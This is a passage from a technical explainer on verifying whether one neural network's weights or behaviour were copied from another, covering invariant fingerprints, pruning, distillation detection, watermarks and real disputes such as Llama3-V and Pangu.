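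X′ = UᵀW_Q C C⁻¹ W_KᵀU = UᵀXU

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches space in different directions. Rotating the space before or after doesn't change these amounts, so X and X′ have the same singular values. Zhang and colleagues prove this for permutations, but their proof uses only UUᵀ = 1, so it holds for every rotation.

SELF's other invariant is the list of eigenvalues of Y = W_QᵀW_K. U cancels, giving Y′ = CᵀY(Cᵀ)⁻¹. If Yv = λv, then Y′(Cᵀv) = λ(Cᵀv), so every eigenvalue λ of Y is also an eigenvalue of Y′. The products AB and BA of two matrices always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the non-zero eigenvalues of Y are also those of X, and both halves of the fingerprint describe X.

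Zhang and colleagues take the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, scale every list to length 1, and add up the absolute differences between two models. They tested the invariance on OPT-1.3B, which has no rotary encoding and so permits any invertible C. After a random reordering of the residual stream, the distance from the original was 0.0049. After random changes of basis in the heads of all eight layers, it was 0.0259, the largest value in the tests. These distances would be zero without rounding. For comparison, here are some distances from Llama 2 7B:

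| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | Same weights, rounded | 0.016 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Instruction training | 0.82 |
| Sheared-Llama 2.7B | Pruned, then trained further | 9.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Trained on 500 billion more tokens | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B, before further training | Pruned | 23.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Unrelated | 34.5 |
| MPT-7B | Unrelated | 44.6 |

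Zhang and colleagues count any distance below 24 as a sign of copying. They chose this threshold because it gave the highest accuracy (99.6%) on LeaFBench, so that figure is somewhat optimistic. The choice of layers also matters a lot. The gap between the most distant related model and the nearest unrelated one is 11.3 with the first eight layers but negative with the last eight, so the two groups overlap there.

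Ito and colleagues found that small networks trained from ten different seeds had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers. The unrelated models in SELF's tables differ from one another in design or training data, not just in seed. Two companies that followed the same recipe might therefore get models with closer fingerprints than those unrelated models have.

HuRef, an older method, includes the tokens in the calculation. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, HuRef combines the input embeddings with products of weight matrices to get three invariant terms. One such product, EXEᵀ, has a row and a column for each chosen token and stays the same when the stream rotates, because E′X′E′ᵀ = EU UᵀXU UᵀEᵀ = EXEᵀ. Each row and column belongs to a known token, so the two models' tables can be compared entry by entry, without reducing them to sorted lists. But the result depends on which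 tokens the verifier uses, so the owner shouldn't choose them in a dispute. Zhang and colleagues searched for tokens that would make Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike, and after 100 rounds the similarity had risen from 28% to 95%.

In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026), He, Chen and colleagues summarise a model most compactly, with eight numbers whatever its depth. They take the 128 largest singular values of one feed-forward matrix in each layer, divide them by their sum and calculate exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) from the resulting shares pᵢ. The result is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. For example, four equal singular values give 4, and a single dominant one gives about 1. Averaging these results over eight groups of neighbouring layers gives the eight numbers. The similarity of two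 models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers.

On 29 pairs of models, the closely related ones scored at least 0.97 and the unrelated ones at most 0.23. Mistral 7B scored 0.92 with a version that had lost 6 of its 32 layers. In a larger test on 120 pairs, using 64 singular values and a threshold of 0.9, He and colleagues found 27 of the 30 related pairs but also flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. Two random lists of eight numbers would pass that threshold only about 3 times in 10,000. The false alarm rate is probably higher than this because the numbers being compared rise and fall with depth in a similar way in many trained models. At 4 in 90, a search through a million unrelated models would produce about 44,000 false alarms.

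A verifier has to calculate an invariant only once for each model, whereas matching needs the weights of both models and a new calculation for every pair. SELF's fingerprint has 4,096 numbers, which take up about 16 kilobytes, and comparing it with a million others is quick. The saving comes from discarding information. For a model with 4,096 residual coordinates, X has almost 17 million entries, and SELF keeps 512 numbers from it. As with colour counts in graph isomorphism, a clear difference rules out an exact copy, but two different networks could share the same values. An invariant also doesn't show which neuron or layer came from where. Invariants are therefore best for picking suspects out of a large collection, and matching can then provide the detailed evidence.

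### Split and pruned neurons

A neuron can be split into two without changing the function if both new neurons keep its incoming weights and bias and their outgoing weights sum to the original's. For example, neuron 1 of the toy network has incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 1. It could become two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias, and outgoing weights 0.4 and 0.6. The output stays the same, but the graph has an extra vertex, so its vertices can't be paired one-to-one with the original's.

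The verifier can instead let several of the suspect's neurons share one partner. It matches each of the suspect's neurons to the most similar neuron in the original, then adds up the outgoing weights of all the neurons matched to the same one. For a split neuron, these sums equal the original's outgoing weights. The next layer's matrix then has as many columns as in the original, and the matching can continue. If the copies of a split neuron are still identical, it is simpler to merge them first, as Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm does. Further training makes the copies differ, and then only the matching works.

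*MeMark*, published in August 2026, tested channel duplication on a spiking network with 128 channels (its version of neurons) and a 32-bit watermark. The researchers copied every channel, divided the outgoing weights between the copies and shuffled the resulting 256 channels. The output scores changed by at most 0.000007, but reading the watermark at the stored positions gave the wrong value for 56.2% of the bits, about the same as guessing. The researchers then ran ordinary inputs through the suspect and a saved copy of the original, and matched the 128 original channels to the 256 new ones by their responses. After this matching, they read every bit correctly.

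The same procedure left 53.1% of the bits wrong on an unrelated model, which shows that the matching didn't create a false watermark. This control was needed because a flexible search could in principle find channels that reproduce the watermark by chance, even though the matching never used the watermark or its secret input.

After the researchers shuffled the 128 channels and then pruned the network by setting 50% or 90% of the weights to zero, matching still recovered the watermark with at most one wrong bit in 32. SpikeGPT, a much larger model with 215 million weights, had 20 separate 64-bit watermarks, and removing 90% of its weights changed none of their bits. However, the channels in that test were still in their original positions, and the pruning made the model useless, raising its error on held-out text (the validation loss) from about 5 to 46.

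Pruning a whole neuron leaves the function unchanged if that neuron contributes nothing, but otherwise changes it, and developers usually train the smaller network further to repair it. The suspect's graph is then, at least roughly, part of the original's. Deciding whether one graph contains another is the subgraph isomorphism problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed placement of the smaller graph in the larger one can be checked quickly, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard because it includes the clique problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another.

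Pruned networks avoid this difficulty for the same reason that relabelled copies avoid the worst case of graph isomorphism. Suppose that 300 of the 512 neurons in the first hidden layer remain. Each still has its 784 input weights and its bias, so the verifier can find it in the sorted list of the original's 512 rows with about nine comparisons. The verifier then knows which 300 columns of the next matrix survived, deletes the other columns from the original's matrix and moves on to the next layer. A long search is needed only if there are large groups of duplicate neurons.

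If the weights have changed as well, linear assignment still works on a table with more columns than rows, pairing each of the suspect's neurons with a different neuron of the original and leaving some of the original's neurons unpaired. In MDIR's comparison of Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the matched residual coordinates lie along a line with a slope of about one half, so the smaller model kept about half of the larger model's coordinates in their old order.

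### Repeated layers and added experts

A copy can also drop or repeat whole layers. To trace each layer's origin, Zhang and Goldstein compare one attention matrix from every layer of one model with the same matrix from every layer of the other and calculate a p-value for each pair. For Llama-3.2-1B, the 16 layers correspond to the first six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then every third layer, and then the last two. REEF, which compares activations, gave high scores to many pairs of layers and couldn't identify the matching ones.

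SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, while Mistral-7B, the model its developers started from, has 32. MDIR shows that SOLAR contains Mistral's layers 1 to 24 followed by layers 9 to 32, which agrees with the developers' own report. Layers 9 to 24 therefore appear twice. A matching that uses each layer once and always moves forward suits a pruned model, but it can't represent the jump back from layer 24 to layer 9, so each SOLAR layer has to be matched independently.

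Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare the same two models by a method borrowed from brain imaging. They run both models on ten texts and use independent component analysis to find 64 groups of neurons in each model that tend to be active together. They then track each group's average activity from token to token and calculate the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, averaged over the texts. The models can have different widths and depths, and relabelling the neurons has almost no effect on the score.

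Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B scored 0.574 on FNF, compared with 0.323 on CKA. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 0.5 as a strong correlation and conclude that the models share an origin. They are right, but FNF's evidence is weaker than MDIR's and gives no map of the layers. The instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B scored 0.575, slightly more than Mistral and SOLAR, the pair with copied weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shared lineage. If the two Qwen models were trained separately, FNF detects both copied weights and similarities between models from one developer, which may share data and training methods.

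Expanding a dense model into a mixture of experts can preserve its function. If every expert starts as a copy of the same feed-forward layer and the routing weights add up to 1, the expanded layer computes exactly what the original did. The experts differ only after further training. The verifier can match each expert separately with the original layer, which makes the matching many-to-one. If the experts are smaller and contain only some of the original's neurons, the verifier needs a partial matching.

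It is often unnecessary to look at the experts. When Zhang and Goldstein compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B, the embeddings and attention matrices matched coordinate for coordinate. Those parts had come from the smaller model, with no sign of reordering.

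## What if the suspect copies the behaviour and not the weights?

The copies discussed so far all started from the original's weights. A rival can also imitate a network's behaviour without access to its weights, producing a suspect that gives similar answers with weights of its own. Whether comparing weights can still detect the copying depends on how far a network's function determines its weights.

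### Testing whether two networks compute the same function

Suppose the verifier has both weight files and asks only whether the two networks are functionally equivalent. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, worked out how hard this is. With one hidden ReLU layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide it. With two hidden layers, or any larger fixed number, the problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. (A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a list of which neurons are active in some region of inputs where the outputs differ.)

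For one hidden layer, the algorithm places the two networks side by side and subtracts one output from the other. The result is again a network with one hidden layer, and the two networks are equivalent exactly when it always outputs zero. Each of its neurons bends the output along one hyperplane (a point if there is one input, a line if there are two), where the neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. Neurons with the same hyperplane can cancel each other's bends, so the algorithm groups the neurons by hyperplane and checks each group. If neuron i has outgoing weight aᵢ, and its weighted sum is cᵢ times that of some fixed neuron in the group, the bends cancel when

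Σ aᵢ |cᵢ| = 0

If this holds for every group, the difference is a single linear formula. Evaluating it at n + 1 well-chosen points, where n is the number of inputs, shows whether it is zero.

For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 both return x. Their difference f − g has two neurons that bend at x = 0, with outgoing weights 1 and −1, and two that bend at x = 1, with outgoing weights −1 and 1. The bends cancel at each point, so f − g is a straight line, and it is zero everywhere because f and g agree at x = 0 and x = 1. But the hidden biases are 0 and 0 in f and −1 and 1 in g, so no reordering or rescaling of the neurons turns f into g.

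Two hidden layers are enough to encode SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula made up of clauses. Stargalla and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0, and turn the formula into a network that outputs

max(0, T(x) − (sum of penalties) + 1/(n + 1))

T(x) is 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and negative otherwise. Each clause adds a penalty of 1 at the assignments that violate it. An assignment that satisfies the formula therefore gives 1/(n + 1). For the formula "not x₁, and either x₁ or x₂", the input (0, 1) gives 1/3, while (1, 0) violates the first clause and gives 0. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 for every input, including fractions, because T is too negative away from the true/false assignments and the penalties are too large near them. So the network is equivalent to one that always outputs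 0 if and only if the formula has no solution, and a fast equivalence test would also solve SAT quickly.

Testing functional equivalence is therefore probably much harder than testing for relabelling, which is GI-complete and so can be done in quasipolynomial time. A quasipolynomial test for functional equivalence would give a quasipolynomial algorithm for every problem in NP.

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that the problem is also coNP-complete even with a small tolerance, where the task is to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a distance ε of each other on a given set of inputs. The first version of their algorithm took about 15 hours to solve nine small benchmark problems. An earlier method that they compare it with had handled pairs of digit classifiers with 64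 inputs and 84 hidden neurons in total.

A verifier who can only send questions to the suspect can't prove that the suspect computes the same function as the original, however many answers match. For any finite list of test inputs between 0 and 1, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) constructs two different ReLU networks, each with three hidden neurons, that agree on the whole list. Each network outputs a small triangular bump between test inputs and zero everywhere else, and the two bumps are in different places. If the test inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, bumps of half-width 0.04 centred on 0.25 and 0.35 are both zero at every test input. Agreement on a million questions can still make large differences unlikely on similar questions.

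### When the function determines the weights

The networks f and g compute the same function with different weights, but they are unusual, because each has two neurons that bend at the same point. For one hidden ReLU layer with generic weights, the function determines the weights up to the order and positive scaling of the neurons. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) attributes this result to Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020). Generic weights have no exact coincidences, such as shared hyperplanes or weights that cancel, which random weights almost never produce.

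Each neuron leaves a crease in the network's output. The position of the crease determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor, and the sharpness of the crease then determines the outgoing weights. The crease alone doesn't determine on which side the neuron is active. However, switching sides changes the output by a linear term, since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), and with generic weights these terms don't cancel across neurons, so the full output determines the active sides too. For these networks, normalising the scale and sorting the neurons is therefore a complete test of functional equivalence.

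With two hidden layers, the second layer can hide a crease in the first. Let z₁ and z₂ be the weighted sums of two neurons in the first hidden layer, and suppose that the only neuron in the second computes

ReLU(2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 1)

Suppose a network's output depends on z₁ and z₂, the inputs to two first-layer ReLU neurons, only through a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 1). The second-layer neuron gives zero unless z₁ is above 0.5, so the crease at z₁ = 0, where the first neuron switches on, never affects the output. Raising the first neuron's bias by 1 moves that crease, and changing the second-layer bias from −1 to −3 keeps the output the same. For an input that originally gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, the second-layer neuron gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 before the changes and 8 − 1 − 3 = 4 after them. A relabelling test returns "no" for this pair of networks because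 their biases differ, even after normalising the scale.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found all the symmetries of this sort for one family of networks. (They count the output layer, so their "three-layer" networks have two hidden layers.) The weights must be generic, and the first hidden layer must be no wider than the input, which makes it a bottleneck. The function then determines the weights up to order and scale, except in three cases that the verifier can recognise from the signs of the second layer's incoming weights and biases:

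- Some neuron has only negative ones. It never activates, so its exact weights don't matter.
- Some neuron has only positive ones. It is always active and acts linearly, which leaves some freedom in how the network represents that linear part.
- Every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and its other weights and its bias are negative. This hides a crease, as in the example.

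These patterns are rare in wide layers because they require many signs to agree. The digit network's hidden layers are much narrower than its input, so a ReLU version of it is a bottleneck network. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' bounds imply that the function determines the weights for between 99.976% and 99.988% of that network's possible weight settings, by volume. With only two neurons in each hidden layer, the bounds are 37.5% and 76.6%. Training doesn't choose signs at random, so the share among trained networks may differ.

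The characterisation also gives a polynomial-time test for functional equivalence:

1. Remove the second-layer neurons that never activate, and use the signs to find out whether the second layer hides a crease.
2. Compare the first hidden layers up to order and scale, leaving out any neuron whose crease is hidden.
3. If no crease is hidden, compare the second layer's creases and the linear formula that each network computes in one region.
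4. If one is hidden, solve for the single shift that would explain the difference in the biases. (If the second layer has only one neuron, some first-layer signs may also differ, and the matched neurons show which.)

Both conditions matter. Without the bottleneck, the problem is coNP-hard. The SAT networks, for instance, lack a bottleneck because their first hidden layer has 4n + m neurons for n inputs and m clauses. The problem is also coNP-hard for bottleneck networks whose weights aren't generic. These could include heavily pruned or coarsely rounded copies, which have many equal weights. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the problem to be hard for wide networks with generic weights too, but they haven't proved it.

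Greater depth adds symmetries that can't be found by examining neighbouring layers alone. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which the function of each neighbouring pair of layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network doesn't determine all of its weights. The first two layers produce only a limited range of values, and within that range the third layer's neurons never switch off. Those neurons therefore act linearly, and their weights can change without affecting the output.

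A positive result from an exact relabelling test proves that two networks compute the same function, but a negative result doesn't prove that their functions differ. In some families of networks, two networks of the same shape compute the same function only if one is a relabelling of the other. In those families, exact equality of the two functions would itself be strong evidence that the weights are related.

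### Distilled students

A distilled model only approximates its teacher, so theorems about exact equality don't apply to it. If the student started from its own random weights, possibly with a different architecture, there is no neuron-to-neuron correspondence to find. A negative weight test is therefore not evidence for or against distillation.

Many students don't start from random weights, though. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach, in which a developer fine-tunes an existing base model on a teacher's answers. Such a student gets its starting weights from one model and its training data from another.

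DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is one of six students that DeepSeek officially distilled from its reasoning model R1, as Rawat and colleagues note. Its weights, however, come from the Qwen family. The eight-number fingerprint of He and colleagues gives it a similarity of 0.985 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, far higher than for any of their unrelated pairs. The score can't show which version of Qwen2.5-7B was the starting point, because the versions are about as similar to one another. The coding and mathematics versions, for instance, score 0.973 and 0.986 with the base model.

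He and colleagues list this pair among the "distillation-related modifications" that their fingerprint withstands. That is accurate, but readers could wrongly conclude that the fingerprint detects distillation, when it detects the weights inherited from Qwen. R1 contributed text and no weights, so the student would presumably match Qwen about as well if DeepSeek had trained it on another teacher's answers. DeepSeek owned the teacher here, so nobody has a complaint, but a weight comparison would give the same result if the teacher had belonged to a rival.

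### Networks reconstructed from their answers

One way of copying a network from its answers alone does reproduce the weights. The function of many ReLU networks determines their weights, so someone who can query such a network in enough detail can in principle work the weights out.

Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have studied this for small ReLU networks. *Normal Alignment* (2026) aims to recover parameters that compute the same function, up to the rescaling and reordering of neurons. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) allows for the same differences when it compares a reconstructed network with the true one, as well as sign flips for activation functions that permit them. In November 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* applied the idea to the feed-forward part of one transformer block, again up to the order of the neurons,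 which is still far from a complete language model.

A structural test already handles the differences that remain after a successful reconstruction, once the verifier has normalised the scales and signs. If the original has a hidden crease, queries can't determine the corresponding bias, so the test shouldn't count a mismatch in that bias against the owner.

A match of this kind rules out independent training, but it doesn't show that anyone took the weight file. To tell theft from reconstruction, the owner would need other evidence, such as server logs showing an unusual stream of questions.

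### Unrelated models already give similar answers

If the suspect is an ordinary distilled student, the remaining evidence is in its answers. The original model's owner might suspect copying if both models make the same odd mistakes, but language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes anyway.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard's data, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when their designs and developers differed, so shared errors may become weaker evidence of copying as models improve.

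The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Answers that leaked into the training data may explain some of this correlation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and found strikingly similar responses from different model families, some sharing long passages word for word. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from such results that counting companies or model families can overstate how independent a group of models is.

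Shared web text and similar training methods probably explain much of this, and distillation may explain some of it. Rawat and colleagues think the ancestry of modern models is so entangled that it is often unclear which model learned from which. This makes it hard to assemble a set of models that are certainly unrelated.

As with matched weights, similar answers are weak evidence of copying until the verifier knows how similar they would be without it. Much of the difference between the tests published in 2026 is in how they estimate this baseline.

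### Comparing the suspect with reference models

The test in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* gives the suspect a few ordinary questions and calculates the probability of each token in its answers under the original and under three other public models, which serve as a baseline. A small trained network turns these probabilities into a score, which is high if the suspect is closer to the original than to the baseline models.

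At a fixed false-alarm rate of 3%, the output test detected 89% to 93% of the models derived from each of three reasoning models, and 54%, 87% and 100% of those derived from three standard language models. It did worst on Llama-3.1-8B, where the weight-based method HuRef detected 90% of the same suspects. With a threshold fixed in advance on separate models, the output test was right in 82% to 96% of cases.

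A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for a test used to accuse someone of copying. If a verifier screened 1,000 models, ten of them derived from the original, a test that detects 90% of derived models would flag nine of those and about 30 unrelated ones. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* recommends using the result as supporting evidence, not as proof. Its suspects were fine-tuned, merged, quantised or differently deployed models, so the error rates don't carry over to distilled students.

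*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to distillation. It measures the teacher's confidence in the suspect's answers and in reference models' answers to the same questions, then tests whether that confidence is consistently higher for the suspect's. But a suspect can resemble the teacher more than the reference models do for innocent reasons, such as similar training data, so the result depends heavily on the choice of reference models.

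### Comparing the suspect with its own past

Rawat and colleagues use an earlier version of the suspect as the baseline. For each candidate teacher, they collect answers to public prompts and calculate

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ_S is the suspect's average surprise per token at the teacher's answer (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token), and ℓ_R is the earlier version's. A high score means that the suspect has become better at predicting this teacher since the earlier version. The subtraction removes the advantage of teachers whose text is easy for any model to predict.

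To test the method, they distilled four small models from three teachers using two sets of prompts, which gave 24 students, and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. The table shows how often each method picked the true teacher from four candidates:

| True teacher | Suspect's likelihood alone | Overlap in wording alone | Likelihood relative to the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
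| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 28.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Guessing would give 25%. The first two methods sometimes did far worse than that, because they consistently favoured the wrong teacher.

Rawat and colleagues also tested real models, including the six R1 students, and report near-perfect accuracy for students with a single teacher. In the worked example, the suspect's weights can therefore be traced to Qwen, while its answers can be traced to R1.

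Choosing the best of four candidate teachers is easier than deciding whether any distillation took place. To conclude that it did, the method requires the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a calibrated margin and to come first on two separate sets of prompts. It also assumes that the suspect had at most one teacher. It needs the suspect's token probabilities and an earlier version of the suspect that is as free as possible of the teacher's influence. If the developer has released only one model, there may be no public earlier version, although a court could ask for one.

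In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) create their own baseline by training some "shadow" models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then check which group the suspect resembles in how well it predicts the teacher's reasoning. The test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, but the study used only one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and suspects based on a single model, Llama-3.2-3B.

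### Watermarks that survive distillation

An owner can avoid having to find a suitable baseline model by watermarking their model's text in advance. Some providers do this by letting a secret key influence the random choice of each token. The text reads normally, but a student model trained on it picks up a faint statistical trace of the key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

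Chang and colleagues look for the trace as follows:

1. Ask the suspect questions in the subject where the owner suspects distillation, such as mathematics.
2. Calculate how the weights of a small, fixed "probe" model would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely, and average these changes.
3. Do the same for the teacher's answers under the true key and under many decoy keys that the owner never used.
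4. Remove the changes that answers from ordinary, unwatermarked models also produce.
5. Rank the keys by how well their remaining changes line up with the suspect's.

If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the true key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 decoys, the chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000. This also holds for an unrelated model that happens to write like the teacher, so similar answers alone don't make the true key more likely to come first.

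Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the worked example. Each of the watermark's random choices depends on a stretch of neighbouring text called the context window. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students with the shortest of three windows and 45% with the longest. The best earlier method that needs only the suspect's text detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

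The test still misses many students, so a negative result doesn't clear the suspect. The test also covers only the subject the verifier chose to examine. Quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning left the trace detectable, but further ordinary training on clean text can weaken it in the answers. Even then, a verifier with white-box access can still find the trace in the student's weights.

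A positive result is strong evidence that the suspect learned from text produced with the owner's key, whatever its weights look like. It doesn't show how the developer got that text, because querying the teacher directly and training on a public dataset that contains its answers could both produce a positive result.

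## What have weight comparisons settled in real disputes?

People have compared weights in at least three public disputes over language models. In 2024, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after a Chinese team showed that it was almost certainly a copy of the team's own model. In 2025, Huawei denied that its Pangu Pro MoE model came from Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026, the South Korean company Upstage rebutted a claim that its Solar Open model came from a Chinese model. None of these disputes depended on a hidden reordering of neurons, although neuron order may have affected a later analysis of Pangu. Anyone could download the weights in all three cases.

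### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

At the end of May 2024, two Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, and Mustafa Aljadery of the University of Southern California released Llama3-V, a model that answered questions about images. Within days, a user named pzc163 complained in a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had developed. The code was also the same apart from reformatting and renamed variables, and the tokenizer included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had only just defined.

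The MiniCPM team replied in the same thread that, after renaming the parameters, it could run the Llama3-V weights with MiniCPM's code. It also tested an unannounced skill, reading Chinese characters from bamboo strips of the Warring States period. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the team had spent months scanning and annotating these characters and hadn't published the data.

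MiniCPM and Llama3-V gave exactly the same answer on 87% of about 1,000 images, while no other pair of models built on Llama 3 agreed on any. MiniCPM got 236 images wrong and Llama3-V got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both have been wrong on about 46. The figures also imply that the models gave the same wrong answer on roughly 120 images.

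A script in TomoshibiAkira's *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights* (2024) subtracts each array of one model from the array with the same name in the other, position by position. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a secondhand account, reports that the differences followed a normal distribution with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014, as if someone had added a little noise. This fits the MiniCPM team's finding that a noisy version of its own model scored almost the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo characters. For weights of typical size 0.01, such noise would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Subtraction gives differences this small only if the neurons are still in their original order, so there was no permutation to find.

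The language part of both models came from Meta's Llama 3, so their weights would have been related even if the two teams had worked separately. The more telling evidence came from what Meta hadn't supplied, such as the component that passes images to the language model and the training on private data.

Sharma and Garg apologised and admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, report that the Llama3-V team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model. The model's behaviour on unpublished data probably did more than the weights to settle the matter.

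### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices. This gives four curves per model, one for each type of matrix, of standard deviation against depth. They rescaled every curve to mean 0 and variance 1 and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves.

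The correlations were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, with an average of 0.927. Among twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The baseline is small, since twelve models give only 66 pairs, many of them between related models. But the statistic is reasonable, and it did nearly as well as MDIR on LeaFBench, where it is called PDF.

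Reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change its standard deviation, so this test couldn't have shown whether anyone had reordered the neurons. The accusation also rested partly on code. Zhang Xinyue (2025) reports on the news site TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". A notice like this shows that somebody reused code, which open licences often allow, but it is little evidence of where the weights came from.

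Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day that it had not made Pangu by continuing to train another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab added that the model was the first large one built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder, the HonestAGI analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

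*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), which introduced MDIR, provided the strongest evidence a month later. It compared the embedding tables of the two models on the 101,486 tokens that their vocabularies share and found a trace of 3,862. For the 5,120 residual coordinates of Qwen2.5-14B, the p-value formula gives evidence only when the trace is above about 278. The attention and feed-forward weights also matched. Zhang warns that rounding errors make p-values this small inexact, but an error of a few per cent couldn't explain a trace fourteen times the threshold.

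It is unclear whether a position-by-position comparison would have failed in this case. Zhang describes the solved matrices as nearly permutation matrices and discusses the case under "comprehensive obfuscation", a combination of changes that can include reordering the neurons. But a permutation matrix can also leave every coordinate in place, and Zhang doesn't describe the order that the method found.

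Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, and the trace is hard to explain otherwise. Huawei denies the reuse, and no court or neutral examiner appears to have ruled on it.

### Solar Open and GLM

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. His evidence was the cosine similarity between the models' LayerNorm weights, the learned gains in their normalisation steps. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives the similarity as 96.8% in certain sections, while Sionic AI's later account gives 0.99. The claim mattered because Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme to build national AI models. Digital Today reports that the first evaluation, due that month, would eliminate one of them.

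Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that the company had trained the model from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily, he called the similarity a statistical illusion and pointed out that the compared weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model.

The small share is a weak defence, since 0.0004% of 100 billion weights is still 400,000 numbers, which is plenty for a test. The real problem is that normalisation gains are mostly positive and close together. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although one is high where the other is low. If we subtract the average, 1, from every entry, the similarity becomes −1. In general, two unrelated lists with mean μ and standard deviation σ have a cosine similarity of about

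μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This is 0.968 when the standard deviation is 18% of the mean, and 0.99 when it is 10%. Two unrelated models could therefore easily reach the scores in the accusation.

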